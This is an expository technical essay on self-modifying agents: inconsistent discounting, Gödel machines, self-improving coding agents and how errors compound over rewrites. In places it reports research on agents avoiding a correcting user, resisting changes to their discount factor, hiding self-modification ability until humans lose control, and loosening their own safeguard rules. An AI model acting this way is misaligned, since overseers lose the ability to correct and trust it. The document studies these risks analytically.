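A sophisticated agent that can't bind itself has to treat its later versions as other players in a game. Lattimore and Hutter give each step its own player, who chooses the action for that step and judges the whole series of rewards by that step's weights. A policy is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if, after every history, the player whose turn it is can't do better by changing its action while the others keep to the policy. In the three-step example, the equilibrium is to take the 4 units at once.

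Every discount matrix has at least one equilibrium policy, under the same kind of conditions that ensure an optimal policy exists. The proof first ends the game after a finite number of steps and finds an equilibrium by working backwards from the last step. It then moves the cut-off later and later, and shows that some sequence of these equilibria converges to an equilibrium of the full game.

There may be more than one equilibrium, however, and they needn't be equally good. The growing prize with a two-step window has exactly two. In one, the agent is ready to claim at every odd step. It claims 1/2 at step 1, because the version at step 2 would wait for step 3, which is outside the window of step 1. In the other, the agent is ready to claim at every even step, so it waits at step 1 and claims 2/3 at step 2.

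Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first player could choose the better equilibrium because it moves first. But they say that the general problem of how players would settle on an equilibrium is surprisingly little studied, and they count it as another reason to prefer consistent schemes. Multiple equilibria can also arise without a sharply cut-off window. Ekeland and Lazrak (2008), in *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent*, found them in a continuous-time model of economic growth where a government weighs the welfare of successive generations.

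The power to rewrite changes this game. In the better equilibrium, the version at step 2 claims 2/3 because it expects the version at step 3 to wait. If the step 2 version could bind its successor by rewriting it, it would wait and make the successor claim 3/4 at step 3. That claim is worth nothing to the first version because step 3 lies outside its window. So the first version can't just announce the equilibrium it prefers. It has to install a successor that will claim the prize at step 2 without reconsidering.

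### What a hyperbolic discounter would turn into

A hyperbolic discounter with access to its own code would want its successors to keep using today's weights. It would not turn itself into an exponential (also called geometric) discounter, although this is often claimed. *A hypothesis concerning discounting* (abramdemski, 2012), a short LessWrong post, correctly describes how the agent would fix its hyperbola to one point in time, after which its discounting would flatten out over the rest of its life.

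If the agent freezes its discount weights on day 0, day t keeps a weight of 1/(1 + t) no matter what the current day is. On day 10, the successor compares 10 units with a weight of 1/11 against 15 units with a weight of 1/16, so it waits, as the agent on day 0 wanted.

The successor becomes more patient as it gets older. On day 0, one more day of delay multiplies a reward's weight by 1/2. On day 10 it multiplies the weight by 11/12, or 0.92, and on day 100 by 101/102, or 0.99. No single discount factor γ matches all three ratios, so an agent that switched to any fixed γ would rank some options differently from how it ranks them today, and would do worse by its current standard.

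*Portfolio Time Consistency and Utility Weighted Discount Rates* (2024) gives a general formula for the discount rate of an investor who commits to a plan at time 0. If f is the discount function, the rate at time s is −f′(s)/f(s). For f(s) = 1/(1 + s), with s in days, the rate is 1/(1 + s), which falls from 100% a day at the start to about 9% on day 10 and 1% on day 100.

The frozen hyperbola is closely related to what Lattimore and Hutter call power discounting, which gives step t a weight of t^(−β), with β greater than 1. They find it attractive because it is consistent and its effective horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, so nobody has to choose a horizon in advance. Requiring β to be greater than 1 keeps the sum of the weights finite, whereas the plain hyperbola's weights, 1/(1 + t), have an infinite sum. An agent that froze the plain hyperbola could therefore face an infinite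 total over an endless future, and the proofs of the previous section would no longer apply to it.

The mistaken statement may go back to Strotz, who derived an exponential, but only for a person who can't bind himself. In his model, such a person acts as if he discounted geometrically, at the rate his true weights are falling at the present moment. For 1/(1 + delay), this gives a γ of about 0.37 per day. Relative to day 0, an agent that froze its weights on day 0 gives day 100 a weight of about 0.01, whereas the person in Strotz's model gives it about 4 × 10^(−44).

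Even people who can't bind themselves don't necessarily act as if they discount exponentially. Strotz assumed continuous time and a person who at each moment divides a fixed amount over a very short interval. He noted that a model in which each period's self chooses only that period's consumption appears to be more complicated. In *Portfolio Time Consistency and Utility Weighted Discount Rates*, the investor who plays the subgame-perfect strategy also acts as if discounting at a particular rate, but that rate can vary.

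### A time-inconsistent AGI

Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, apply these ideas to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad, human-like abilities. They argue that theorists have borrowed the economists' standard discount function without noticing that it guarantees consistency over time. Rationality doesn't require that function, because economists call an agent rational if it has complete and coherent preferences and acts on them. An agent can meet that standard every day and still disagree with its past self.

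They describe the same rewrite as the LessWrong post. An agent with weights of 1/(1 + t), where t is the delay in days, can switch to 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the number of days since the rewrite. Each day, m grows by one and the delay to any given date shrinks by one, so the weight of that date stays the same.

This rewrite is a useful test of Omohundro's argument that agents will preserve their utility functions. Omohundro makes an exception for agents that change themselves to influence others, and Miller and Yampolskiy build on it by treating the AGI's future selves as those others. But the rewrite can also be read as an ordinary case of goal preservation. If the agent leaves its code alone, the formula 1/(1 + delay) will rank the same two dates differently tomorrow, so the agent has to change the formula to keep today's ranking.

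Miller and Yampolskiy list six reasons why an AGI might still leave its preferences alone, at least at first:

- Its creators may have prevented it from changing its utility function.
- It may dislike the change itself, or the change may set back its other goals.
- It may have other ways to bind its future self.
- It may want to hide its ability to modify itself until humans can no longer control it.
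- It may have more urgent things to do. Because the universe is expanding, every nanosecond of delay puts some resources permanently out of reach.
- Clocks run at different rates near a black hole or at very high speeds, so it may lack a reliable measure of elapsed time.

Most of these reasons disappear in the model of Everitt and colleagues, where rewriting is always possible, takes no time and has no direct effect on utility or observations. In that model, an agent that foresees its own inconsistency and stands to lose by it should rewrite itself at the first step. Some of the reasons merely postpone the change, which can be harmful. In the example of the 10 and 15 units, an agent that waits until day 2 to freeze its weights will freeze a preference for the option that is wrong as judged on day 0.

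The third reason is the most worrying for safety. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that an AGI might bind its successor by reducing its intelligence and resources or by corrupting its information. The successor would know what its predecessor wanted and that the predecessor had been better placed to decide, so it might defer. They add that this is dangerous because a weakened successor may make poor decisions, and that it won't work if the successor faces too many situations for the predecessor to cover with instructions in advance.

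Miller and Yampolskiy say that if an AGI's utility function emerges unpredictably from its code, it will almost certainly be time-inconsistent, since most ways of discounting are. This is true when weights depend on delay, where geometric discounting is the only exception, but weights attached to dates are always consistent. Their conclusion therefore depends on which kind of weighting is likely to emerge, and they offer no evidence about this. Their advice that programmers who can choose a utility function should choose a time-consistent one holds either way.

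### Agents that ignore their own inconsistency

An agent can also disagree with its later versions because its utility function changes. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt et al., 2019) studies this case in agents that judge the future by their current reward function. If someone changes that function halfway through, such an agent may spend several steps pushing rocks into a goal area and then clear them out to make room for diamonds.

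The researchers distinguish two ways of planning for this. A TI-considering agent (TI stands for time inconsistency) predicts that its later actions will follow the new reward function. Their earlier paper called this the realistic agent. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its present reward function will guide all its later actions.

They compare the two in a small grid world. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function rewards rocks until the agent passes a user who corrects the function. The best TI-considering agent avoids the user and gathers rocks, while the best TI-ignoring agent makes no effort to avoid the user and gathers diamonds.

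Here the agent's failure to foresee its own change of mind is an advantage. The researchers conclude that the choice between TI-ignoring and TI-considering agents depends on whether it is more important for the agent to protect its reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. The learning algorithm may also determine which kind of agent results. The researchers cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning may naturally produce TI-ignoring agents, and that some variants of SARSA, a related algorithm, may produce TI-considering ones.

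The same trade-off looks worse with an inconsistent discount scheme. An agent that ignores the shift in its discount weights has no motive to bind its successors, but it also never claims the growing prize. A designer can avoid that failure by choosing a consistent scheme, but consistency doesn't make the agent accept corrections. A realistic agent with a constant γ of 0.9 will still resist a change to 0.99.

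### Bargaining instead of rewriting

Successive versions of an agent that disagree could sometimes gain by striking a bargain, as people with different aims often do, instead of trying to overrule each other. In the example of the 10 and 15 units, taking the 10 leaves the agent on day 0 only 0.028 worse off and the agent on day 10 7.5 better off.

Suppose there is also a chore that costs 1 unit on day 10 and brings 20 units on day 100. On day 0, the agent values the chore at 20/101 − 1/11, or about 0.107, so it wants its successor to do it. On day 10, the chore is worth 20/91 − 1, or about −0.78, so the successor would rather skip it. The two could agree that the successor will take the 10 units and do the chore. This is worth about 0.08 more to the agent on day 0, and about 6.7 more to the successor on day 10, than waiting for the 15 units and skipping the chore.

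The bargain is hard to enforce. On day 10, the agent can take the 10 units and skip the chore, and the version that made the bargain is no longer there to object. A third party could enforce the bargain, or the agent might be one that keeps such bargains even when it would gain by breaking them.

An agent with unlimited power to rewrite itself doesn't need to bargain, because on day 0 it can make its successor both wait for the 15 units and do the chore. Bargaining is more attractive when the agent can bind itself only partly, or when a later version can undo what an earlier one did. Suppose that on day 0 the agent can buy a lock that will cost 0.03 to open on day 2. If it foresees that by then it will be willing to pay up to 0.040 to open the lock, it won't buy it.

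The earliest version has an advantage because it moves first, but this doesn't make its preferences better than its successors'. Strotz compared the situation to a family in which the eldest brother controls the income from an estate, and each year the eldest dies and the next takes over. He doubted that there was any neutral way to decide whose wishes should prevail. He suggested letting people bind themselves only for a period starting a couple of years ahead, because he trusted their judgement more about distant dates than about immediate pleasures.

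## How patient an agent must be for a costly self-improvement to pay

The proofs that a perfect optimiser gains nothing by rewriting itself assume that choosing a move takes no time. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) restates Hibbard's proposition explicitly for agents with unlimited resources, before turning to the harder case of limited ones. An agent on real hardware can do better with a better program, but it has to spend time producing that program. Whether the rewrite is worthwhile therefore depends on how much weight the agent gives to later gains.

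Suppose an agent earns 0.5 units of utility per step. It can stop earning for 50 steps while it rewrites its software, and earn 0.6 per step from then on. Modification-independence fails here because the rewrite itself affects utility.

### Two thresholds

Suppose first that the agent counts every step equally up to a deadline, with N steps left. Carrying on earns 0.5·N. Rewriting earns 0.6·(N − 50), which is larger when

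0.1·N > 30, or N > 300

The agent gives up 25 units during the rewrite and recovers 0.1 per step afterwards. It therefore needs 250 steps after the first 50 to break even.

With geometric discounting and no deadline, carrying on is worth 0.5/(1 − γ). Rewriting is worth γ^50·0.6/(1 − γ), because the higher yield starts 50 steps late. Rewriting pays when

γ^50 > 0.5/0.6, or γ > (5/6)^(1/50) ≈ 0.9964

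This corresponds to an effective horizon of about 275 steps, close to the 300 that the agent with the deadline needs.

| γ | Effective horizon | Value of carrying on | Value of rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 50 | 36.3 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 100 | 93.4 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 500 | 570.7 |

Suppose a rewrite takes c steps, during which the agent produces nothing, and raises its yield per step from a to b. An agent that values its next N steps equally gains from the rewrite if N > c·b/(b − a). An agent with an infinite horizon and discount factor γ gains if γ^c > a/b. For a 50-step rewrite that raises the yield from 0.5 to 0.6, the thresholds are 300 steps and a γ of about 0.9964. Small improvements require much more patience. If the same rewrite raised the yield only to 0.505, the thresholds would be 5,050 steps and about 0.9998. Uncertainty also raises the thresholds. If the rewrite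 to 0.6 had a 50% chance of leaving the yield at 0.5, they would be 550 steps and about 0.9981.

The discounting agent makes the same choice whenever the opportunity arises. The agent with the deadline accepts the rewrite only if more than 300 steps remain. If it is going to rewrite itself, it should start at once, because it loses 0.1 units for each step it delays. Neither agent will abandon a rewrite that was worth starting, because it has less left to give up as the work proceeds. An agent with γ = 0.99 would refuse to start this rewrite but would finish one already under way if the rewrite needed at most 18 more steps.

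Some self-improvements are worthwhile only in combination. Suppose the agent can spend 10 steps building an editing tool that doesn't raise its yield but cuts the main rewrite from 50 steps to 20. With γ = 0.995, carrying on without either change is worth 100. The tool alone lowers this to 95.1 and the main rewrite alone lowers it to 93.4. An agent that assessed each change separately would therefore reject both, even though together they raise the value to 103.2.

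### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that weighs such investments by formal proof. The machine has a single life of T steps, and at any time it maximises

u = E[r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T)]

where r is the reward at each step and E is the expectation given what the machine knows. There is no discount factor. The sum resembles a fixed deadline, except that the machine may not know T in advance and may be able to extend its life through its own actions. This is only Schmidhuber's typical example. The design accepts any utility function that designers can write down formally, including a discounted one.

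The initial software contains a problem solver, such as a standard learning algorithm, that deals with the environment, and a proof searcher that looks for useful rewrites. It also contains axioms that describe the hardware, the time each instruction takes, the possible environments, the utility function and the initial software itself. Describing the initial software within itself isn't circular, since a program can print its own code.

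The searcher tries out short programs called proof techniques. Each one can propose a rewrite and build a proof about it, using only axioms, valid inferences and facts about the machine's current state. The searcher then checks whether the proof has arrived at what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

u(switch to the new program at time t₁) > u(don't switch at time t₁)

The time t₁ lies slightly in the future because checking and switching take time. If t₁ hasn't passed, the machine waits until then and hands control to the new program, which may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher. Schmidhuber also gives a relaxed version that replaces > with ≥, so the machine changes itself as soon as it can prove that the change won't make things worse.

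The search proceeds in phases. Each proof technique has a probability P, typically higher for shorter programs. In phase i, every technique with P of at least 2^(−i) runs for up to 2^i·P steps. A technique with P = 1/8 gets one step in phase 3 and 128 steps in phase 10. The search takes at most a constant multiple of the time any successful technique would need alone.

That constant is roughly 1/P, or about a million for a technique with P = 2^(−20). Analyses of algorithms usually ignore constants, but this one matters to a machine with a finite life, because a proof that takes a thousand steps to write might take about a billion to find. The machine can shorten the search by speeding up its own searcher, provided it lives long enough to find a proof that doing so is worthwhile. Schmidhuber notes that this proof may be easy. The machine needn't calculate its exact future reward to justify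 doubling the speed of a subroutine if the change takes negligible time compared with T.

The machine may also prove that it should stop an investment early. Schmidhuber imagines starting it with AIXI(t,l), a general problem solver with a very long set-up phase that yields no reward. In a world where pressing a lever brings the highest possible reward, a short proof could show that the machine should interrupt the set-up and start pressing.

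### Why switching has to beat further search

If the machine doesn't switch, its current software, including the proof searcher, keeps running. The right-hand side of the target theorem therefore includes the value of every rewrite the searcher would later find.

Suppose the machine has 1,000 steps left and is considering the 50-step rewrite that raises its yield from 0.5 to 0.6 per step, in a version that deletes the searcher. Switching now is worth 0.6·950 = 570. If the machine keeps searching, it earns 0.5 per step for 10 steps and then finds another 50-step rewrite, which raises the yield to 0.7. Waiting is therefore worth 5 + 0.7·940 = 663. The target theorem, which says that switching now is better than searching further, is false, so a machine with true axioms can't prove it and the search continues. If the better rewrite were 500 steps away, waiting would be worth only 250 + 0.7·450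 = 565, and the machine should switch.

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem generalises this to any formalizable utility function and any consistent set of axioms. It holds that once a Gödel machine has proved a rewrite useful, carrying it out is better than waiting for the proof searcher to produce another. As *The New AI* puts it, none of the alternatives "is worth waiting for".

"Globally optimal" is a weaker guarantee than it sounds:

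- The machine may never find a rewrite. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and some useful rewrites may have no proof. Others may have proofs that take longer to find than the machine has left to live.
- The theorem compares a rewrite with those the machine's own searcher would find, rather than with all possible programs. With a poor searcher, the best available switch may be to a mediocre program.
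- The expected reward depends on the axioms, and consistent axioms can still be false. A machine with a false axiom about its environment could prove that a ruinous rewrite is useful.
- Higher utility doesn't imply wider ability. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) distinguishes a proof that a change raises utility from a proof that the agent can now solve problems beyond the reach of its existing resources.

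*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the guarantee to a scheme for self-improving language models. Someone outside the system still has to supply the axioms and the utility function, which the system can read but not change.

### Coding agents that test their rewrites

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proofs with tests. They argue that proving a change beneficial is impossible in practice, since even an extra testing tool may help an agent in one setting and confuse it in another. Their system, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), starts with one coding agent, which consists of a fixed language model and a small body of modifiable Python code with tools for running commands and editing files.

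In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few children, but every agent in the archive has some chance of being picked. The parent examines records of its own test performance, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The system tests the resulting child on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. The child doesn't have to outscore its parent, so a change that brings no immediate gain can still lead to a better agent several generations later.

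After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The full system did better than a version in which the original agent wrote every modification, so that improvements in coding didn't feed back into the rewriting. It also did better than a version that kept no archive and always modified the latest agent. These comparisons suggest that letting improved agents write the modifications and keeping an archive both help, at least with these tasks and models.

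Zhang and colleagues state the key assumption that an agent that scores better on coding tasks is also better at improving itself. This is plausible because rewriting oneself is a coding task. But a score measures an agent's current ability, and an investor needs to know what its successors will be able to do.

### An agent's score and its descendants' scores

In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption on the family trees of agents produced by DGM and by the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which edits its own full codebase (*Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, 2026). They compared each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. The correlations ranged from 0.27 to 0.44, depending on the method, the benchmark and the weighting. At 0.44, an agent's own score accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in its best descendant's score.

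Their alternative, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), scores an agent by the share of tests passed by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. Suppose each agent takes 20 tests. One agent passes 12 and its two children pass 8 each, while another passes 8 and its two children pass 12 and 13. The first agent has the better score of its own, but its clade has passed 28 of 60 tests and the second agent's clade has passed 33 of 60, so HGM is more likely to build on the second. It chooses partly at random so that clades with few test results still get a chance.

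To check this measure fairly, the researchers left out the agent's own results and the branch containing its best descendant. When they weighted agents by the number of tests behind each prediction, the measure's correlation with the best descendant's score was 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. Without the weighting, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.87.

Part of the advantage of pooling a clade's results may come from having more data. An agent that passes half of 60 tests has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, and that noise weakens any correlation. Pooled results are less noisy, which Wang and colleagues count as a strength of the method. The best descendant's score also depends on how many descendants the search allowed an agent to have. The correlations show that an agent's measured score predicts its descendants' performance poorly, but they don't show how well its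 true ability would predict that performance.

The researchers then ran all three methods from the same starting agent, with the same models and a limit of 800 test evaluations.

| Method | SWE-bench (60 tasks) | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
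| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

On SWE-bench, HGM's agent solved 34 tasks and DGM's solved 32, a difference too small to show which method finds better agents. HGM's advantage in computing time is much larger, though some of it comes from running tests and modifications in parallel. In a longer run on all 500 tasks of the benchmark's human-checked version, HGM raised an agent's score from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark not used in the search, the improved agent solved 83, its original version solved 72, and the leading human-designed agent solved 82 with the same model.

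Wang and colleagues also prove that a system that knew the true long-run value of each clade could reproduce the choices of a Gödel machine. Their version is simpler than Schmidhuber's. It finds proofs without using any resources, each modification uses one unit of a fixed budget, and only the final agent's score counts. In the investment example, this is like giving all the weight to the last step. The 50 idle steps then don't reduce utility, so the rewrite is worthwhile whenever the agent can finish it before the last step, instead of only when more than 300 steps remain. The experiments therefore can't show how patient an agent should be when it also has to produce utility along the way, but they are relevant to how it might recognise a worthwhile modification.

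In DGM, a fixed, hand-written procedure generates the instructions for each modification. *Hyperagents* (2026) makes that procedure editable too, so progress no longer depends on an agent's skill at rewriting itself improving along with its skill at the task. This matters most outside coding, where being good at a task may not make an agent better at editing software. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes a Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which a reviewer agent assesses each piece of work before the full test and evolves alongside the coding agent.

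Reported scores have risen too. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), the system in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) reached 78.3% on the 60 SWE-bench tasks and 93.3% on Polyglot. That system used a different language model from HGM, so the scores don't show how much of the difference comes from the search method.

### Rewrites that spoil later learning

A rewrite can also do the opposite of an investment, raising utility now but reducing what the agent can learn later. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) calls this the utility-learning tension, a phrase used in the title of an earlier version of the paper.

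The simplest example is a learner that sorts points on a line into two groups by the sign of a polynomial. It raises the polynomial's degree by one whenever this improves its utility on the data at hand. With degree 9, it can fit any labelling of 10 distinct points, so a perfect fit to 10 points is no evidence that it will label the next one correctly. Each increase in degree can look like an improvement even as a good fit becomes weaker evidence that the learner will label new points correctly.

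The standard measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of points for which a set of prediction rules can produce every possible labelling. For polynomials of degree d on a line, it is d + 1. The paper's main theorem is that the agent keeps a general guarantee of learning if and only if the set of all rules it could come to use through its rewrites has a finite VC dimension. Under this guarantee, a known number of examples is enough to find, with high probability, a rule nearly as good as the best in the set, whatever process generates the data.

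Limiting each version of the agent separately isn't enough, because an agent that can choose among infinitely many versions may be able to fit anything, even if each version has only one rule and therefore a VC dimension of 0.

The learner in this analysis accepts a change whenever it can prove an immediate gain in utility. A more patient agent could weigh the lost learning against that gain. Suppose a rewrite would raise the yield per step from 0.5 to 0.6 at once but end all further learning, while an agent that refused it would earn 0.5 for 100 steps and 0.8 after that. Refusing is better if more than 150 steps remain before a deadline or, with discounting and no deadline, if γ^100 > 1/3, which means a γ above about 0.989. But the agent has to foresee the lost learning, which its results on the present data may not reveal.

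The proposed "Two-Gate" test accepts a change only if the new version stays within a set of rules whose VC dimension has a fixed limit, and its error on separate validation data falls by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is the most that the measured error of any rule in the set is likely to differ from its true error, and τ is a chosen margin. If the measurements before and after the change are each off by at most ε, the true error falls by at least τ. This also limits how many changes the agent can accept. If the true error starts at 0.30, the lowest possible error is 0.10 and τ is 0.02, the agent can accept at most 10 changes.

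An agent that loses the guarantee may still learn well. The paper acknowledges that large neural networks often learn far better than worst-case theory predicts. Its strongest negative result, in which the agent keeps accepting changes until the guarantee disappears, requires a utility function that rewards flexibility for its own sake. The main theorems also assume independent examples from an unchanging source, but an agent's actions often affect the data it sees.

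*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the argument to human oversight. Training from human feedback works only if the agent can generalise from a limited number of corrections. An agent that has lost that ability by rewriting itself might keep performing well while corrections no longer have much effect.

The agent can rewrite the Two-Gate rule along with the rest of its software unless someone prevents it. If a more flexible successor would raise the agent's utility, the agent has a reason to loosen the rule's limit. Wang, Dorchen and Jin suggest making the rule unchangeable, enforcing it from outside, or requiring every change to the rule to preserve the same limit. They don't claim to have solved the problem of protecting the rule.

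## How discounting lets an imperfect optimiser's errors grow

The proof by Everitt and colleagues that rewriting is harmless covers only perfect optimisers. A real agent's estimate of what a successor will achieve is usually slightly off, so it may accept a rewrite that causes a small loss. Tětek and colleagues found that under geometric discounting, such an agent's loss can grow exponentially until the agent achieves nothing.

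### Theorem 7

An ε-optimiser is an agent whose choice has a value within ε (epsilon) of the best attainable. Both values are calculated from the moment of the choice and take into account the successors that will make the later moves. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, if the maximum value of 100 is attainable, an agent with an ε of 0.01 gets at least 99.99.

Theorem 7 assumes that the agent is an ε-optimiser at step 1. Let L_t be its expected loss at step t. This is the best value attainable from step t on, minus the value that the agent's versions will actually obtain from then on, averaged over the histories the agent might have reached. Then

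L_t ≤ min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

The proof has three steps:

1. A loss of L_t at step t is a loss of γ^(t−1)·L_t as measured from step 1.
2. The agent could have made the same moves before step t and the best moves from then on. At step 1 it therefore falls short of the best attainable value by at least γ^(t−1)·L_t. By assumption it falls short by at most ε, so γ^(t−1)·L_t ≤ ε.
3. Dividing by γ^(t−1) gives the first limit. The second holds because an agent can't lose more than the highest possible value.

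The paper compares the version in charge at step t with the original policy restored at that step. The proof gives the same limit when the comparison is with the best attainable value, which is at least as high as the original policy's value.

The limit on loss grows by a factor of 1/γ at each handover. If the first version loses nothing at step 1, its successors can lose the full ε, which is ε/γ when measured from step 2. With γ = 0.99, the limit grows by about 1% per step. A limit of 0.01 at step 1 becomes 0.02 by step 70, 0.1 by step 231 and 1 by step 460. By step 918 it covers all 100 units.

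The theorem limits only the average loss, and an unlucky agent can lose everything much sooner. Suppose the first observation is an unusual one with probability ε·(1 − γ), which is 1 in 10,000 here. A successor that acts perfectly after the usual observation, but earns nothing after the unusual one, costs 0.0099 units in expectation. An agent with an ε of 0.01 may install it, and if the unusual observation occurs, the loss is total at step 2. (The paper's own version of this example has the two observations the wrong way round, so the agent would fail in the likely case.)

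### A chain of policies that nearly reaches the limit

To show that the limit is realistic as a worst case, Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that almost reaches it. The agent has two moves, a good one that earns 1 and a bad one that earns 0, and it always makes the same observation. Its policies form a chain π_1, π_2, π_3, ..., in which each policy installs the next. The early policies make the good move, and all later ones make the bad move, with the switch coming as early as the tolerance at step 1 allows.

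With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the first 917 policies make the good move, and the agent earns nothing from step 918 onwards. The future after step 917 is worth 100·0.99^917, or about 0.0099, when measured from step 1, so π_1 is an ε-optimiser, but it is worth 100 when measured from step 918. Between those steps, the loss is close to the limit. At step 500, the loss is 1.50 units and the limit is 1.51. For any γ, the chain's loss is at least γ times the limit.

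Measured from step 2, the second policy in the chain already falls 0.01004 units short, which is slightly more than ε. The theorem does not prevent π_1 from installing this policy, because the assumption applies only to the agent's choice at step 1.

The damage in this example is easy to undo. If someone restored π_1 at step 918, it would start the chain again and earn 1 at each of the next 917 steps. The second part of Theorem 7 generalises this. After any history for which the original policy is still an ε-optimiser, restoring it loses at most ε and may recover far more. But no one in the model can restore it, because Tětek and colleagues leave out any mechanism for human operators to correct the agent. They present their result as a reason to do more research on such mechanisms.

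### How soon the loss can become total

The loss can become total once the two limits in the theorem meet, at

t = 1 + ln(ε·(1 − γ)) / ln γ

The table applies this to an agent with ε = 0.01.

| γ | Highest possible value | Steps for the limit to double | Total loss possible near |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | step 67 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | step 917 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | step 11,500 |

More patient agents are safe for longer, partly because 0.01 is a smaller share of 1,000 than of 10. For this reason, Tětek and colleagues advise comparing losses with the highest possible value. If ε is instead a thousandth of that value in each case, the loss becomes total after about 67, 688 and 6,905 steps, which is about seven effective horizons whatever the discount factor.

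Making the agent more accurate delays the possible total loss much less than making it more patient. With γ = 0.99, reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 postpones that loss from about step 917 to about step 1,146. Each further tenfold reduction in ε adds 229 steps. To rule out a total loss during the first million steps, the agent would need an ε of roughly 10^(−4363).

### What the worst case leaves out

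The loss is never more than ε by the agent's own standard at step 1. The agent in the chain gives up 0.0099 units out of 100, and someone who shares its discount weights and judges from step 1 has no reason to object. Tětek and colleagues accept this, but they think the result becomes a serious problem when designers care about the agent's long-term performance and have added the discount factor only for convenience. In slides for a workshop talk, they call exponential discounting "the culprit" and propose studying alternatives such as a finite period without discounting.

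The theorem also does not show that an imperfect agent will deteriorate. An agent that wastes 0.0001 units at every step forever is an ε-optimiser with ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, and its loss is 0.01 measured from any step. An agent loses everything only if it concentrates its errors in the distant future, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that. It shows only that an agent with this level of accuracy might not notice if it did. If two successors behave identically until step 918 and one then fails completely, their values at step 1 differ by less than 0.01.

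Tětek and colleagues study the worst case to find out whether formal guarantees are possible, and they note that not every such agent will perform this badly. They suspect that errors would grow similarly under a range of realistic models, but they don't prove it. Their model puts a strict upper limit on each error. If errors were random, usually negligible but occasionally large, the analysis would be quite different.

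Tětek and colleagues doubt that an agent in their model could protect itself by learning how inaccurate it is and becoming reluctant to rewrite itself, because its reasoning about its own errors is subject to the same errors. They leave open whether an agent would be more cautious if it could reason more precisely about its own limits than about the world.

### How much of the damage comes from rewriting

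A single fixed policy can copy the behaviour of any chain of rewrites, including this one. The policy "make the good move up to step 917 and the bad move afterwards" never rewrites itself. It is an ε-optimiser at step 1, but it loses everything from step 918 on. If the only requirement is accuracy at step 1, an agent that can't rewrite itself can deteriorate just as badly as one that can.

Yet Tětek and colleagues conclude that self-modifying agents can lose exponentially more than agents that can't modify themselves. Their comparison depends on a stronger assumption about the fixed agent, that it is an ε-optimiser after every history. This is a natural assumption because if the same decision procedure makes every choice, it should be about as accurate at step 918 as at step 1. A self-modifying agent may have replaced its procedure by then, and the replacement need not be as accurate as the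 original.

Rewriting is dangerous in this model because it can remove the source of the agent's accuracy. If every successor also had to be an ε-optimiser when it took over, the loss at each step would be at most ε. Proving this is harder than judging a successor's discounted value today, because it requires knowing how well the successor will choose in situations to which discounting now gives almost no weight.

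### Wrong utilities, wrong beliefs and impatience

The other agents in the paper optimise perfectly, but their utility function differs from the correct one, their beliefs about the world are inaccurate, or they discount too steeply. Tětek and colleagues derive a limit on the loss in each case. In the table, γ_c is the correct discount factor and k is the number of steps it takes for the agent's own weights to halve.

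| Flaw | Limit on the loss | Example with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Utility off by up to ε at each step | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 2 of 100 units for ε = 0.01 |
| Belief off by up to ε at each step | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 99.5 of 100 units for ε = 0.01 |
| Discount factor γ too low | about (2·γ_c^k − 1)/(1 − γ_c) | 867 of 1,000 units for γ_c = 0.999 |

The limit for wrong utilities (Theorem 9) follows from adding up the errors. If the utility of each step is off by at most 0.01, the value of any policy is off by at most 0.01·100 = 1. In the worst case, the agent overrates the policy it chooses by 1 and underrates the best policy by 1, so it loses 2. This can happen if a good move earns 1 and a bad move earns 0.98, but the agent's utility function assigns 0.99 to both. The agent is then indifferent between them and may make the bad move every time.

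Random errors do less damage than errors arranged in the worst way. In a similar environment where each utility is randomly too high or too low by 0.01, within the usual bounds of 0 and 1, the agent may lose 0.5 units on average.

Wrong beliefs are much more harmful. In Theorem 11, ε is the most that the agent's probability for any set of next observations can differ from the true probability. An error of 0.01 recurs at every step, so the chance that the agent's forecast still matches reality can fall to 0.99^100, or 37%, after 100 steps.

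For example, suppose the agent earns 1 at each step until something breaks, and nothing after that. A risky move breaks something 2% of the time, and a safe move never does. If the agent believes both have a 1% risk, it may make the risky move every time and lose about two-thirds of the 100 units it could have earned. The limit of 99.5 is therefore too high by a factor of at most about 1.5 in this case, and Tětek and colleagues show that the factor is never more than 2. To bring the limit down to about 2 units, the error in the agent's beliefs would have to be 0.0001.

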